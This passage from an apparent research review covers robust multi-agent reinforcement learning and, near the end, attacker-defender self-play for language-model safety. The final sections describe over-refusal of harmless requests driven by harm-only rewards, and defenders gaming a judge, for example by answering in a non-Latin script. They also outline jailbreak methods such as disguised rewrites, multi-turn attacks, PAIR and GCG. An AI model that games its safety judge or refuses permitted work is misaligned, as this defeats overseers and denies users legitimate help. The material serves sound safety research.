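$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \theta) - J(\pi, \theta) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ is an opponent or environment from the set $\Theta$. It also selects the balanced policy. The almost unbeatable opponent has little influence, because even the best policy gets only 1 against it. Unlike the average and CVaR, minimax regret does not need to know how often each opponent appears. It does need the best achievable return in each case, which designers usually have to estimate.

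In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used estimated regret to choose training conditions for two-player games. The method, MAESTRO, keeps a population of earlier opponents and stores, for each one, environments where the learner's regret is high. It then trains the learner on the opponent-environment pairs with the highest regret. It considers pairs because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average may not make the hardest combination.

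Domain randomisation, which averages over many environments, is simpler than adversarial training and avoids its instability. Lee and Lee note that its success depends on the range of conditions the designer chooses. Averaging also gives rare dangers little weight. In the table, an average-maximising agent would give up the bold policy only if the strong opponent appeared far more often.

Some of these alternatives are equivalent to worst-case methods, as CVaR is to optimising against an imaginary adversary. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses a similar equivalence for exponential utility, another way to penalise variable returns. In this equivalence, the adversary can change the probabilities by any amount but is penalised for the change, much as Morimoto and Doya's disturber is penalised for the force it applies.

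### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Critics object that worst-case training sacrifices ordinary performance to prepare agents for events that will never happen. The results are mixed. Lee and Lee report that unregulated disturbances often ruin performance under normal conditions, and Morimoto and Doya's robust controller needed extra swings. But Pinto and colleagues' agents did better on average even when nothing disturbed them, perhaps because the adversary kept exposing them to situations they handled badly. The objection is therefore strongest when the adversary is too powerful or the uncertainty set is too large.

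In the first example, the gamble is worth 5.8 at a total-variation radius of 0.1, 1.8 at 0.5 and nothing at 0.8, where nature can make the worst state certain. Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, have a similar limit. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that with a small set, the problem is nearly the same as the ordinary one. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability in the model, only the worst possible path matters, however unlikely it is. For the gamble, that happens at $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

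Designers can also fit the uncertainty set to their data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that learn from recorded experience, building sets from samples of how valuable each action might be. A box-shaped set allows every action to take its lowest plausible value at once. An ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the samples accounts for how the values vary together, so it can exclude such unlikely combinations. Many cautious methods for recorded data use an uncertainty set implicitly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one standard method is equivalent to a robust problem in which only the rewards are uncertain.

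When the model is estimated by counting outcomes, the expected sampling error is a rough guide to the radius. With three possible outcomes and $n$ observations, the average total-variation error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2/n}$. This bound is 0.1 for 50 observations and 0.01 for 5,000. The robust agent prefers the certain 6.5 to the gamble once the radius exceeds about 0.086. After 50 observations, choosing the certain 6.5 is reasonable, though it gives up 0.3 on average if the model is right. After 5,000, the agent should take the gamble unless the designer expects the environment to change.

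## Robustness in cooperative teams

In a cooperative team, all agents share one reward, so the danger is that a teammate breaks down, is replaced by an unfamiliar agent or comes under an attacker's control. Each other agent $i$ then faces teammate policies $\pi_{-i}$ that differ from those it learned to work with.

### Why a trained team can fail

Self-play does little to make cooperative teams robust. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out that exposing a partner's weakness lowers the team's shared reward, so agents learn to avoid doing so. For example, two simulated cooks that always pass each other clockwise never learn what to do when a partner goes the other way. Self-play exposes many more weaknesses in zero-sum games, where each agent gains by exploiting the other's.

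In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested StarCraft II teams after randomly disabling one or two of their units. Most teams won far less often, including those trained against attacks on their observations or actions.

IBAL randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each training episode. It hides the groups from each other and sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to the larger group's. In battles with eight marines on each side, teams trained this way won 88.4% of the time with one marine disabled. When the researchers gave agents misleading values instead of hiding the other group, the win rate was only 38.5%. On a second map, the win rates were closer, at 88.7% and 77.6%.

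IBAL needs some extra computation, and attacking too many agents at once stops the team from learning the task. But in a more random version of StarCraft, IBAL teams also did better than the others when nothing went wrong.

### Where a fault enters

Lee and colleagues write one step under attack as

$$\tilde{o} \sim f(\cdot \mid o), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{o}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{a}} \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s, \hat{\mathbf{a}}), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

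An observation fault $f$ changes what agents see, and an action fault $\nu$ changes the actions they carry out after choosing, as when a motor jams or an attacker takes over the controls. An environment fault changes $P$ itself. If $f$ and $\nu$ are fixed, the agents face an ordinary team problem with altered dynamics, so any algorithm for training teams applies.

A faulty message is much like a faulty observation for the agent that receives it, but its effects can last longer. While a lost message only withholds information, a manipulated one misleads the receiver. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that a manipulated message also distorts how the receiver interprets later messages.

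In one *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) task, agents pool their maps of detected objects. Stale or conflicting data cut the F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, from 95.8 to 14.0, while lost and late messages did little harm. The shared map keeps the highest value that any agent reports for each place, so a missing report changes little but a false alarm always remains. In tasks that required communication, every kind of fault was destructive.

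### Self-sabotage

Lauffer and colleagues use a small game to explain why training one agent to minimise its teammate's return, as Gleave and colleagues did with opponents, fails to prepare a team for bad partners. Both players receive the payoff shown. The row player is the agent that should become robust, and the column player is the adversary.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
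| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always plays E. If the row player chooses A with probability $p$, its return is $-p - (1-p) = -1$ for every $p$. No change of policy improves this return, so the row player learns nothing. The adversary also harms its own payoff, which Lauffer and colleagues call self-sabotage.

Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. If $O_i$ is the adversarial objective and $\mathrm{BR}$ the set of best responses, agent $i$ solves

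$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

C is the best reply to A, and D is the best reply to B, but E is never a best reply, so the condition rules it out. The adversary can now hurt a partner that plays A only by choosing D, and the partner can respond by playing B more often. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, its return is $p$ against C and $1-p$ against D, so its highest guaranteed return is 0.5, at $p = 0.5$. In a two-player zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because minimising the opponent's return is already a best response.

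### Steering the adversary through a practice partner

It is hard to enforce this condition directly, so Lauffer and colleagues developed an algorithm called Rational Policy Gradient, or RPG. Each adversarial agent gets a practice partner, the manipulator. The agent itself only ever learns to earn a high return with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective by influencing what the agent learns, a technique known as opponent shaping. One update has five steps:

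1. Copy the current agents.
2. Let each copy take one or more learning steps towards a higher return with its manipulator.
3. Pair the updated copies with each other and measure the adversarial objective.
4. Adjust each manipulator to improve that result, using the gradient through the copies' learning steps.
5. Let each real agent take one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

In the small game, if the row player favours A, the manipulator plays B. The adversary then learns D because it earns 1, and D is also the reply that hurts the row player. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

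An agent trained only with its manipulator might fail with a real partner just because that partner is unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a little training with the real partners, weighted at 0.1 to 0.15 in the larger games. Too much of this training would remove the manipulator's influence.

The best-response condition still allows some kinds of sabotage. For example, in a task that needs two contributors, doing nothing is a best response to a partner that also does nothing. RPG probably avoids this outcome because an agent paired with an idle manipulator earns no reward from which it could learn to be idle, but Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training ends in rational policies.

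### What Rational Policy Gradient achieved

The researchers tested RPG in matrix games, several kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, the coin-collecting game STORM and a reduced version of the card game Hanabi. They compared it with self-play and with five adversarial methods, four of which they also combined with RPG.

One of these methods, adversarial diversity, tries to produce a varied set of teams. It rewards agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with members of other teams. In a small Overcooked kitchen, this produced sabotage:

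| Method | Score with own partner | Score with another team's member |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser when they met a stranger. CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to prevent this by making it hard for agents to tell which kind of partner they have. Lauffer and colleagues show that this confusion cannot always help. Suppose an action scores 0.9 instead of 1 with an agent's own partner but lowers a stranger's score from 0 to −1. If the stranger's score has a weight of 0.25, as in their experiments, switching to that action reduces the agent's objective by 0.1 and increases it by 0.25. The agent therefore benefits from the switch even in a game where it observes nothing and cannot tell its partners apart.

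*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measures sabotage more directly, as the share of episodes that end early when agents play with strangers. In its test, an agent can end the episode at once by leaving the playing area. Agents trained with the paper's method, which uses simulated continuations of real games, ended episodes early less often than agents trained with CoMeDi.

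Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the score of 240 that the small kitchen allows very little real diversity, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they used RPG to attack a fixed self-play agent in the same kitchen, the agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6. The agent relied on everyone moving clockwise, and the attacker had learned to move anticlockwise, which is also a good way to cook. The kitchen therefore has at least two conventions that clash. The agents trained with RPG may have scored 240 with each other because they had learned to adapt.

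The table gives results from a version of STORM in which agents cannot see each other. A return-minimising attacker tries to lower the agent's score, while a regret-maximising attacker looks for behaviour that this agent cannot work with but another trained agent can.

| Agent's training | Score in training | Return-minimising attack, no RPG | Return-minimising attack, RPG | Regret-maximising attack, RPG |
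|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based training with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The attacker without RPG reduces every agent's score to zero by refusing to collect coins, so its results don't distinguish fragile agents from robust ones. The return-minimising attacker with RPG barely lowered the self-play agent's score, but the regret-maximising attacker cut it to 0.16, so one failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe, as was also the case with KataGo.

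Adversarial diversity with RPG gave nearly perfect results with unfamiliar partners in an Overcooked kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other. It barely helped against the regret-maximising attack in STORM, perhaps because an agent that cannot see its partner has no way to adapt.

With its own partners, the diversity version scored as well as self-play in both the small kitchen and STORM, so its main drawback there was the extra computation. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long because it doubles the number of agents, and RPG slows it by roughly another factor of three. RPG's gradient estimates are also noisy, so it needs large batches of games.

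### An attacker with an unknown aim

RPG prepares agents for partners that work in a different but sensible way. A hijacked teammate may behave senselessly, and its goal may not be to minimise the team's reward. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, model this as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private aim and holds beliefs about the others' aims. Each agent has a type $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Type 0 maximises the team's reward, type 1 minimises it, and the types in between pursue other rewards.

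The team does not know which agent $v$ the attacker controls or what the attacker wants. It tries to minimise its Bayesian regret,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(v,\theta)}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \rho_{v,\theta}) - V(\pi, \rho_{v,\theta})\Big],$$

where $\rho_{v,\theta}$ is the attacker's policy and $V$ is the team's expected return. Unlike minimax regret, which considers only the largest regret, this objective averages regret over the possible attackers.

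No team can train against infinitely many types, so Kazari and Dán sort attacks by the damage they do to a fixed, ordinary team policy $\pi_0$. The severity of an attack $\rho$ is

$$\eta(\rho) = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the team's return without an attack and $V_{\min}$ its return under the worst one. Suppose these are 100 and 20. An attack that leaves the team with 85 has a severity of 15/80, or about 0.19, and belongs to the mildest of four equal levels. The method, BATPAL, trains an attacker for each level to do as much harm as it can to the current team while staying within its level against $\pi_0$. The team trains against all of them and receives an estimate of which agent is hostile and how severely.

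This sorting limits the regret of a purely worst-case policy against a mild attack. Against an attack in level $k$ of $K$, the team could always play $\pi_0$ and lose at most $k/K$ of the range from $V_{\max}$ to $V_{\min}$. In the example, a policy with the best worst case for the mildest level has a regret of at most 20, compared with at most 80 if there is only one level. The limit assumes a separate policy for each level, but the real team has one policy and must work out the level as it plays.

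Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with three other robust methods and with MAPPO, an ordinary algorithm for teams. The table gives scaled rewards in a food-gathering game and win rates in a StarCraft battle between teams of five. None of the methods had been trained against the attack used in the comparison.

| Method | Foraging, no attack | Foraging, attack | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, attack |
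|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| MAPPO, no defence | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Team trained against this attacker | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Without an attack, BATPAL did at least as well as MAPPO in all four environments. The other robust methods lost a lot of performance in foraging when there was no attack, and EIR-MAPPO did worse than no defence even when there was one. BATPAL was also tested against each of three unfamiliar attackers in four environments, and had the best result in 11 of the 12 cases.

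In Kazari and Dán's figures, BATPAL beats the other robust methods in only 7 of 12 comparisons against the attacks those methods trained on, although they write that it almost always does. In foraging, for example, Gen-Maxmin scored 0.68 against its own attacker, while BATPAL scored 0.38 against the same attacker. The tests apparently used the same ten attackers against every method, so an attacker trained on the finished BATPAL team might do more damage.

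The estimate of the attacker matters, but greater accuracy does not always help. In the StarCraft battle, removing the estimate cut the win rate under the unfamiliar attack from 0.72 to 0.33, and telling the team the true severity level during training instead gave only 0.34. Kazari and Dán suggest that a severity level does not describe how an unfamiliar attacker behaves, so a team that relies on it completely can go wrong.

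### Depending less on teammates

An older approach avoids attackers in training altogether. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduced MIR3, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the agents' history of observations and actions, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing that history reduces uncertainty about their next actions. It is zero for an agent that always advances and one bit for an agent that copies a teammate's move when two moves are equally likely.

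When a teammate fails, its strange behaviour becomes part of the other agents' histories. Agents whose actions depend less on that history are less likely to overreact. In StarCraft, ordinary agents followed a hostile teammate forward without shooting and died, while MIR3 agents kept focusing fire on one enemy at a time. Under certain assumptions, the MIR3 objective is provably a lower bound on a combination of normal performance and performance under attack.

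The tests of MIR3 were more severe than Kazari and Dán's tests of BATPAL, because a new worst-case attacker was trained against each finished team. MIR3 had the best results under attack in six StarCraft tasks. The teams had extra units, because a single hostile agent made the original battles unwinnable. In a task where ten real robots had to gather in one place, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's.

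MIR3 did not reduce performance without an attack, and it added only 3% to 17% to training time. Maintaining performance depends on a small $\lambda$. In the StarCraft task where the researchers varied it, 0.0005 worked best, and larger values made the team's performance collapse with or without an attack. The researchers expect direct worst-case training to do better than MIR3 when there are only one or two possible threats.

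MIR3 trains agents to mostly ignore their history, which makes them hard to mislead but also makes it harder for them to notice that a teammate has turned hostile. BATPAL agents use their history to estimate who is hostile, so an attacker may be able to mislead them by manipulating it. Neither study compares the two methods.

### Whether robustness carries over

Most of these experiments use games and test only a few kinds of fault. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, covered 18 tasks in robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They report 82,620 experiments, the product of 34 hyperparameter settings, 18 tasks, five random seeds and 27 evaluations, so most are tests of already trained teams.

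One definition of robustness is a team's average return while a disturbance lasts. Resilience is then its average return after the disturbance stops, starting from the state the disturbance left behind. A power grid is robust if the lights stay on during a storm and resilient if it recovers afterwards. Robustness in this sense is averaged over disturbances, although some of them are worst-case attacks.

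The study used 13 disturbances. Twelve were random, greedy or learned interference with the observations or actions of one agent or all agents. The last changed the environment, for example by using a different mass. When disturbances were mild, teams that cooperated well also tended to be robust and resilient, but this link weakened as disturbances grew more severe.

Li and colleagues tested robustness to disturbances in observations, actions and the environment, affecting either one agent or the whole team, and found significantly lower correlations between these categories than within them. They conclude that robustness does not carry over from one category to another, which is stronger than their evidence supports, because lower correlations can still be above zero. The single agent also faced a disturbance twice as strong, so the comparison with the whole team does not isolate the effect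 of the number of agents disturbed. Still, a designer who has tested a team only with noisy actions should not assume that it can cope with noisy observations. MADDPG, an algorithm that keeps adding noise to actions throughout training, held up better under action faults, while MAPPO and the related HAPPO did better with faulty observations.

Ordinary hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Using the best settings for each task raised performance in undisturbed conditions by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. The same settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, a method designed to be robust, by 65.83%. Performance in undisturbed conditions improved alongside robustness, so the gains here did not require giving up ordinary return.

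Teams benefited when the network that predicts returns learned faster than the one that chooses actions. Sharing one network among all agents often hurt, especially when agents had different roles. Saving the best version of a team during training also helped, but Li and colleagues chose that version partly for its robustness and resilience, so a designer can copy this method only by simulating the disturbances in advance.

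If settings alone can change robustness by a third, a new defence may beat an old one partly because its designers tuned it better. The MIR3 experiments reduced this risk by using the same network design and hyperparameters for all methods, though settings that suit one method may not suit another.

### Testing for failures without an attacker

A team can also fail when every part works as intended. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent does what it estimates to be best. Their method, DisQ, looks for starting positions where such failures are likely.

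Agents that share a reward should expect about the same return from the same situation. DisQ adds up their disagreements,

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \Big|,$$

where $Q_i(o_i, a)$ is the return that agent $i$ expects after action $a$. It runs a test only if $D$ at the starting position exceeds a threshold, set so that about one position in ten qualifies. Rejecting a position takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

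An episode counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% under random testing. DisQ worked best in a game where one agent tells another which landmark to approach. With separately trained agents, a genetic search for bad starting positions produced failures in 10.8% of episodes. Adding DisQ raised the rate to 22.7% (1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes), compared with 5% for random testing (1,250 in 25,000).

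DisQ made no practical difference in a game about fighting zombies, where the starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward. In a game about covering landmarks, with three agents that shared one network, DisQ's random tests found failures less often than unfiltered random tests (3.4% against 5%). DisQ also needs a separate value estimate from each agent, so it cannot test standard MAPPO teams.

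Even where DisQ helps, it misses most failures. In the landmark game with two separately trained agents, only 22.3% of failures began with a large disagreement. In another 59.5% it appeared later in the episode, and in 18.2% it never appeared. Two agents that are equally overconfident about a bad plan do not disagree. Low reward is also an imperfect sign of poor coordination. Agents collided in 47.6% of the failures in this game, but also in 21.7% of the other episodes.

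## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Users sometimes word a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. Developers look for such wordings by red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), then train the model to resist the attacks they found. The Go experiments showed that a defence against known attacks may fail against new ones. Several groups have therefore trained an attacker and a defender together, so that each adapts to the other.

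A round of this game starts with a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker, a language model, rewrites the request without changing its intent and tries to provoke a bad answer, which can be harmful help or a refusal of a harmless request. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the result.

### Rewarding safe answers without rewarding refusal

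Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model reasons privately in each role and passes on only its final text. The judge labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has one term of size $h$ for avoiding harmful answers and another of size $f$ for refusing only when it should:

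| Rewritten request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $h + f$ | $h - f$ | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless | $h - f$ | $h + f$ | $-h + f$ |

The attacker gets the negative of these amounts, plus a bonus for preserving the seed's intent. Both roles also get a bonus for following the required format.

Without the refusal term ($f = 0$), refusing always earns $h$. Answering earns at most $h$, and earns $-h$ if the judge finds the answer harmful, so the defender gains nothing by answering. A reward that counts only harm therefore naturally leads to over-refusal, in which the defender turns down harmless requests.

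The refusal term changes this calculation. Suppose that, judging by its wording, a request is harmful with probability $p$, and that a full answer to a harmful request always counts as harmful. Refusing earns $h - (1-2p)f$ on average, and answering in full earns $(1-2p)(h+f)$. Refusing is better when

$$p > \frac{f}{h + 2f}.$$

With $f = 0$, the defender should refuse any request that might be harmful. That includes nearly every request, because the attacker is trained to make harmful requests look harmless. With $f = h$, the defender should answer in full unless the chance of harm exceeds one third.

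The labels still give the defender a reason to answer vaguely. On a harmless request, a vague answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal earns $h + f$, the same as a helpful one. If the request turns out to be harmful, the vague answer loses less than a full one. Because the game doesn't reward the defender for being useful, Liu and colleagues also train the model to imitate its own earlier answers to ordinary requests.

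### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a safety result for a simpler version of the game. In this zero-sum game, the reward $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to request $x$ is −1 if the answer is unsafe, at least 0 if it is safe, and exactly 0 if it is a plain refusal. Let $\pi_D^*$ be the defender's policy in a Nash equilibrium and $V^*$ its average reward there.

The defender could refuse everything and earn 0, so $V^*$ cannot be below 0. The attacker could send any single request every time, so no request can give the defender an average below $V^*$. Together,

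$$0 \le V^* \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every request } x.$$

If some request always led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to it and reduce the defender's reward to −1. This is the usual worst-case guarantee of a zero-sum equilibrium, applied to requests.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender answers every request safely. This follows if the defender always gives the same answer to the same request, but language models usually sample their answers, and the inequality limits only the average reward over those answers. If $V^* = 0$ and safe answers to some request earn 1, the defender could answer that request unsafely half the time without giving the attacker a reason to send it.

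The theorem also allows a defender that refuses everything. Suppose there is a request to which no answer earns more than 0. If the attacker always sends that request, the defender loses nothing by refusing every request, and the attacker gains nothing by switching to another request. Training avoids this equilibrium by making half of the seeds harmless. The proof applies to the rewards in the table only if $h$ is larger than $f$. Otherwise, a harmful answer to a harmless request no longer lowers the defender's reward.

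Even then, the judge's scores determine what counts as "safe". *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because this would be an easy way to evade the judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender, using labels from a majority vote of several experts, which may make the judge harder to fool.

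Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their defenders did not just learn to score well with one judge. A model they trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, still scored better than the original model when rated by WildGuard, their usual judge. They also acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one.

### How well self-play worked

The table gives percentages for several small open models before and after training with Self-RedTeam. The attack columns show how often disguised harmful requests succeeded. "Harmless requests answered" covers harmless requests worded like attacks, and AlpacaEval is a win rate against GPT-4o for general answers.

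| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |

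The models became much safer and refused only a few more harmless requests, but they were still far from the theorem's ideal. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers remained effective. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 40 of 50 harmful goals against the trained 7B model, compared with 44 before training.

The adapting attacker's contribution is less clear. A 7B defender trained without an attacker, but with the same imitation of ordinary answers, failed against 56.6% of WildJailbreak attacks and 15.9% of HarmBench attacks. With self-play, the rates were 48.9% and 16.1%. The seed requests came from WildJailbreak, which favours self-play on that benchmark. The defender trained alone also appears to have seen only plain requests. If so, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of an adapting attacker from that of seeing any disguised requests.

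Self-play made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Liu and colleagues warn that training on the game's rewards alone can make general answers worse. Without imitation, the 14B model's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9 to 21.0. However, a version trained on the same game without private reasoning scored 37.7, and the other Qwen models and Llama showed a similar pattern. The reasoning format therefore seems a more likely cause than the game. Private reasoning did help Llama answer harmless requests worded like attacks. When trained without imitation, Llama answered 85.2% of these requests with reasoning and only 52.8% without it.

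### The case against a zero-sum game

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker's reward should not simply be the negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the defender for complying with harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones. To deflect a request, the defender engages with the user but steers towards safe information. Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so an attacker rewarded for any failure by the defender could succeed by making it produce gibberish, and the defender would learn little about recognising harmful requests.

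Suppose the judge scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for deflection and for compliance. A good deflection scores 9 and 1, a full answer scores 0 and 9, and gibberish scores 0 on both. An attacker that receives the negative of the deflection score gets −9, 0 and 0, so it earns as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer. AdvGame instead gives the attacker the compliance score, which is 1, 9 and 0 for the three answers. For harmless requests, the attacker gets the deflection score. In both cases, it does best by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

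The gibberish problem depends on the judge's scores as well as on the game being zero-sum. Self-RedTeam's judge would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. On a harmful request, the attacker would then get $f - h$ for gibberish and $h + f$ for a harmful answer, so it would still have an incentive to seek the harmful answer. On a harmless request, the defender would get the maximum score for gibberish.

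AdvGame also trains two separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, and that sharing one model between the two roles can teach the attacker to refuse. Liu and colleagues observed the second problem in Llama, which refused about 25% of requests to write attacks. The Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less.

The judge in AdvGame compares answers in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. For each seed, the attacker writes two requests and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each request, then compares the two winning answers to decide which request was the better attack. A request that changes the seed's meaning cannot win. Training makes each model more likely to produce its winning texts and less likely to produce its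 losing ones. The requests and answers come from running averages of the two models, which change more slowly than the models themselves.

### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam compared

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, lower is better for the attacks and higher is better for the last three rows. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's answers, while GCG uses the model's gradients to find often unreadable strings of characters. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

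| Test (%) | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
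| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame was much more resistant to most readable attacks and kept or improved general usefulness. It had no clear advantage against GCG, which is unsurprising because AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language.

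The Qwen comparison is more reliable because Paulus and colleagues used Self-RedTeam models released by Liu and colleagues. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own version from public code. It answered 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 93.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests. A stricter judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because the original Llama scored almost the same in both papers.

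AdvGame also used far more computation than Self-RedTeam. Its training runs could last 48 hours on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Self-RedTeam trained the 7B Qwen model in about three hours on four similar GPUs, or about 12 GPU-hours.

These results do not show that moving away from a zero-sum game caused the improvement. The table below gives attack success rates for versions of AdvGame on Qwen, each with one part changed.

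| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped, but less than comparing answers in pairs or using running averages. Without the running averages, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on the first two benchmarks, even though it still had separate models and a non-zero-sum game. None of these versions gave the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, so they don't test the gibberish argument, though it remains plausible.

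### Low attack rates from refusing too much

AdvGame's Llama defender failed to comply with about 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write harmless requests that looked convincingly harmful, so the defender rarely trained on them. If so, rewarding compliance is not enough, because the attacker also has to write harmless requests that the defender is likely to refuse. Adding such requests to the training data might help, but the researchers left them out to study the game by itself.

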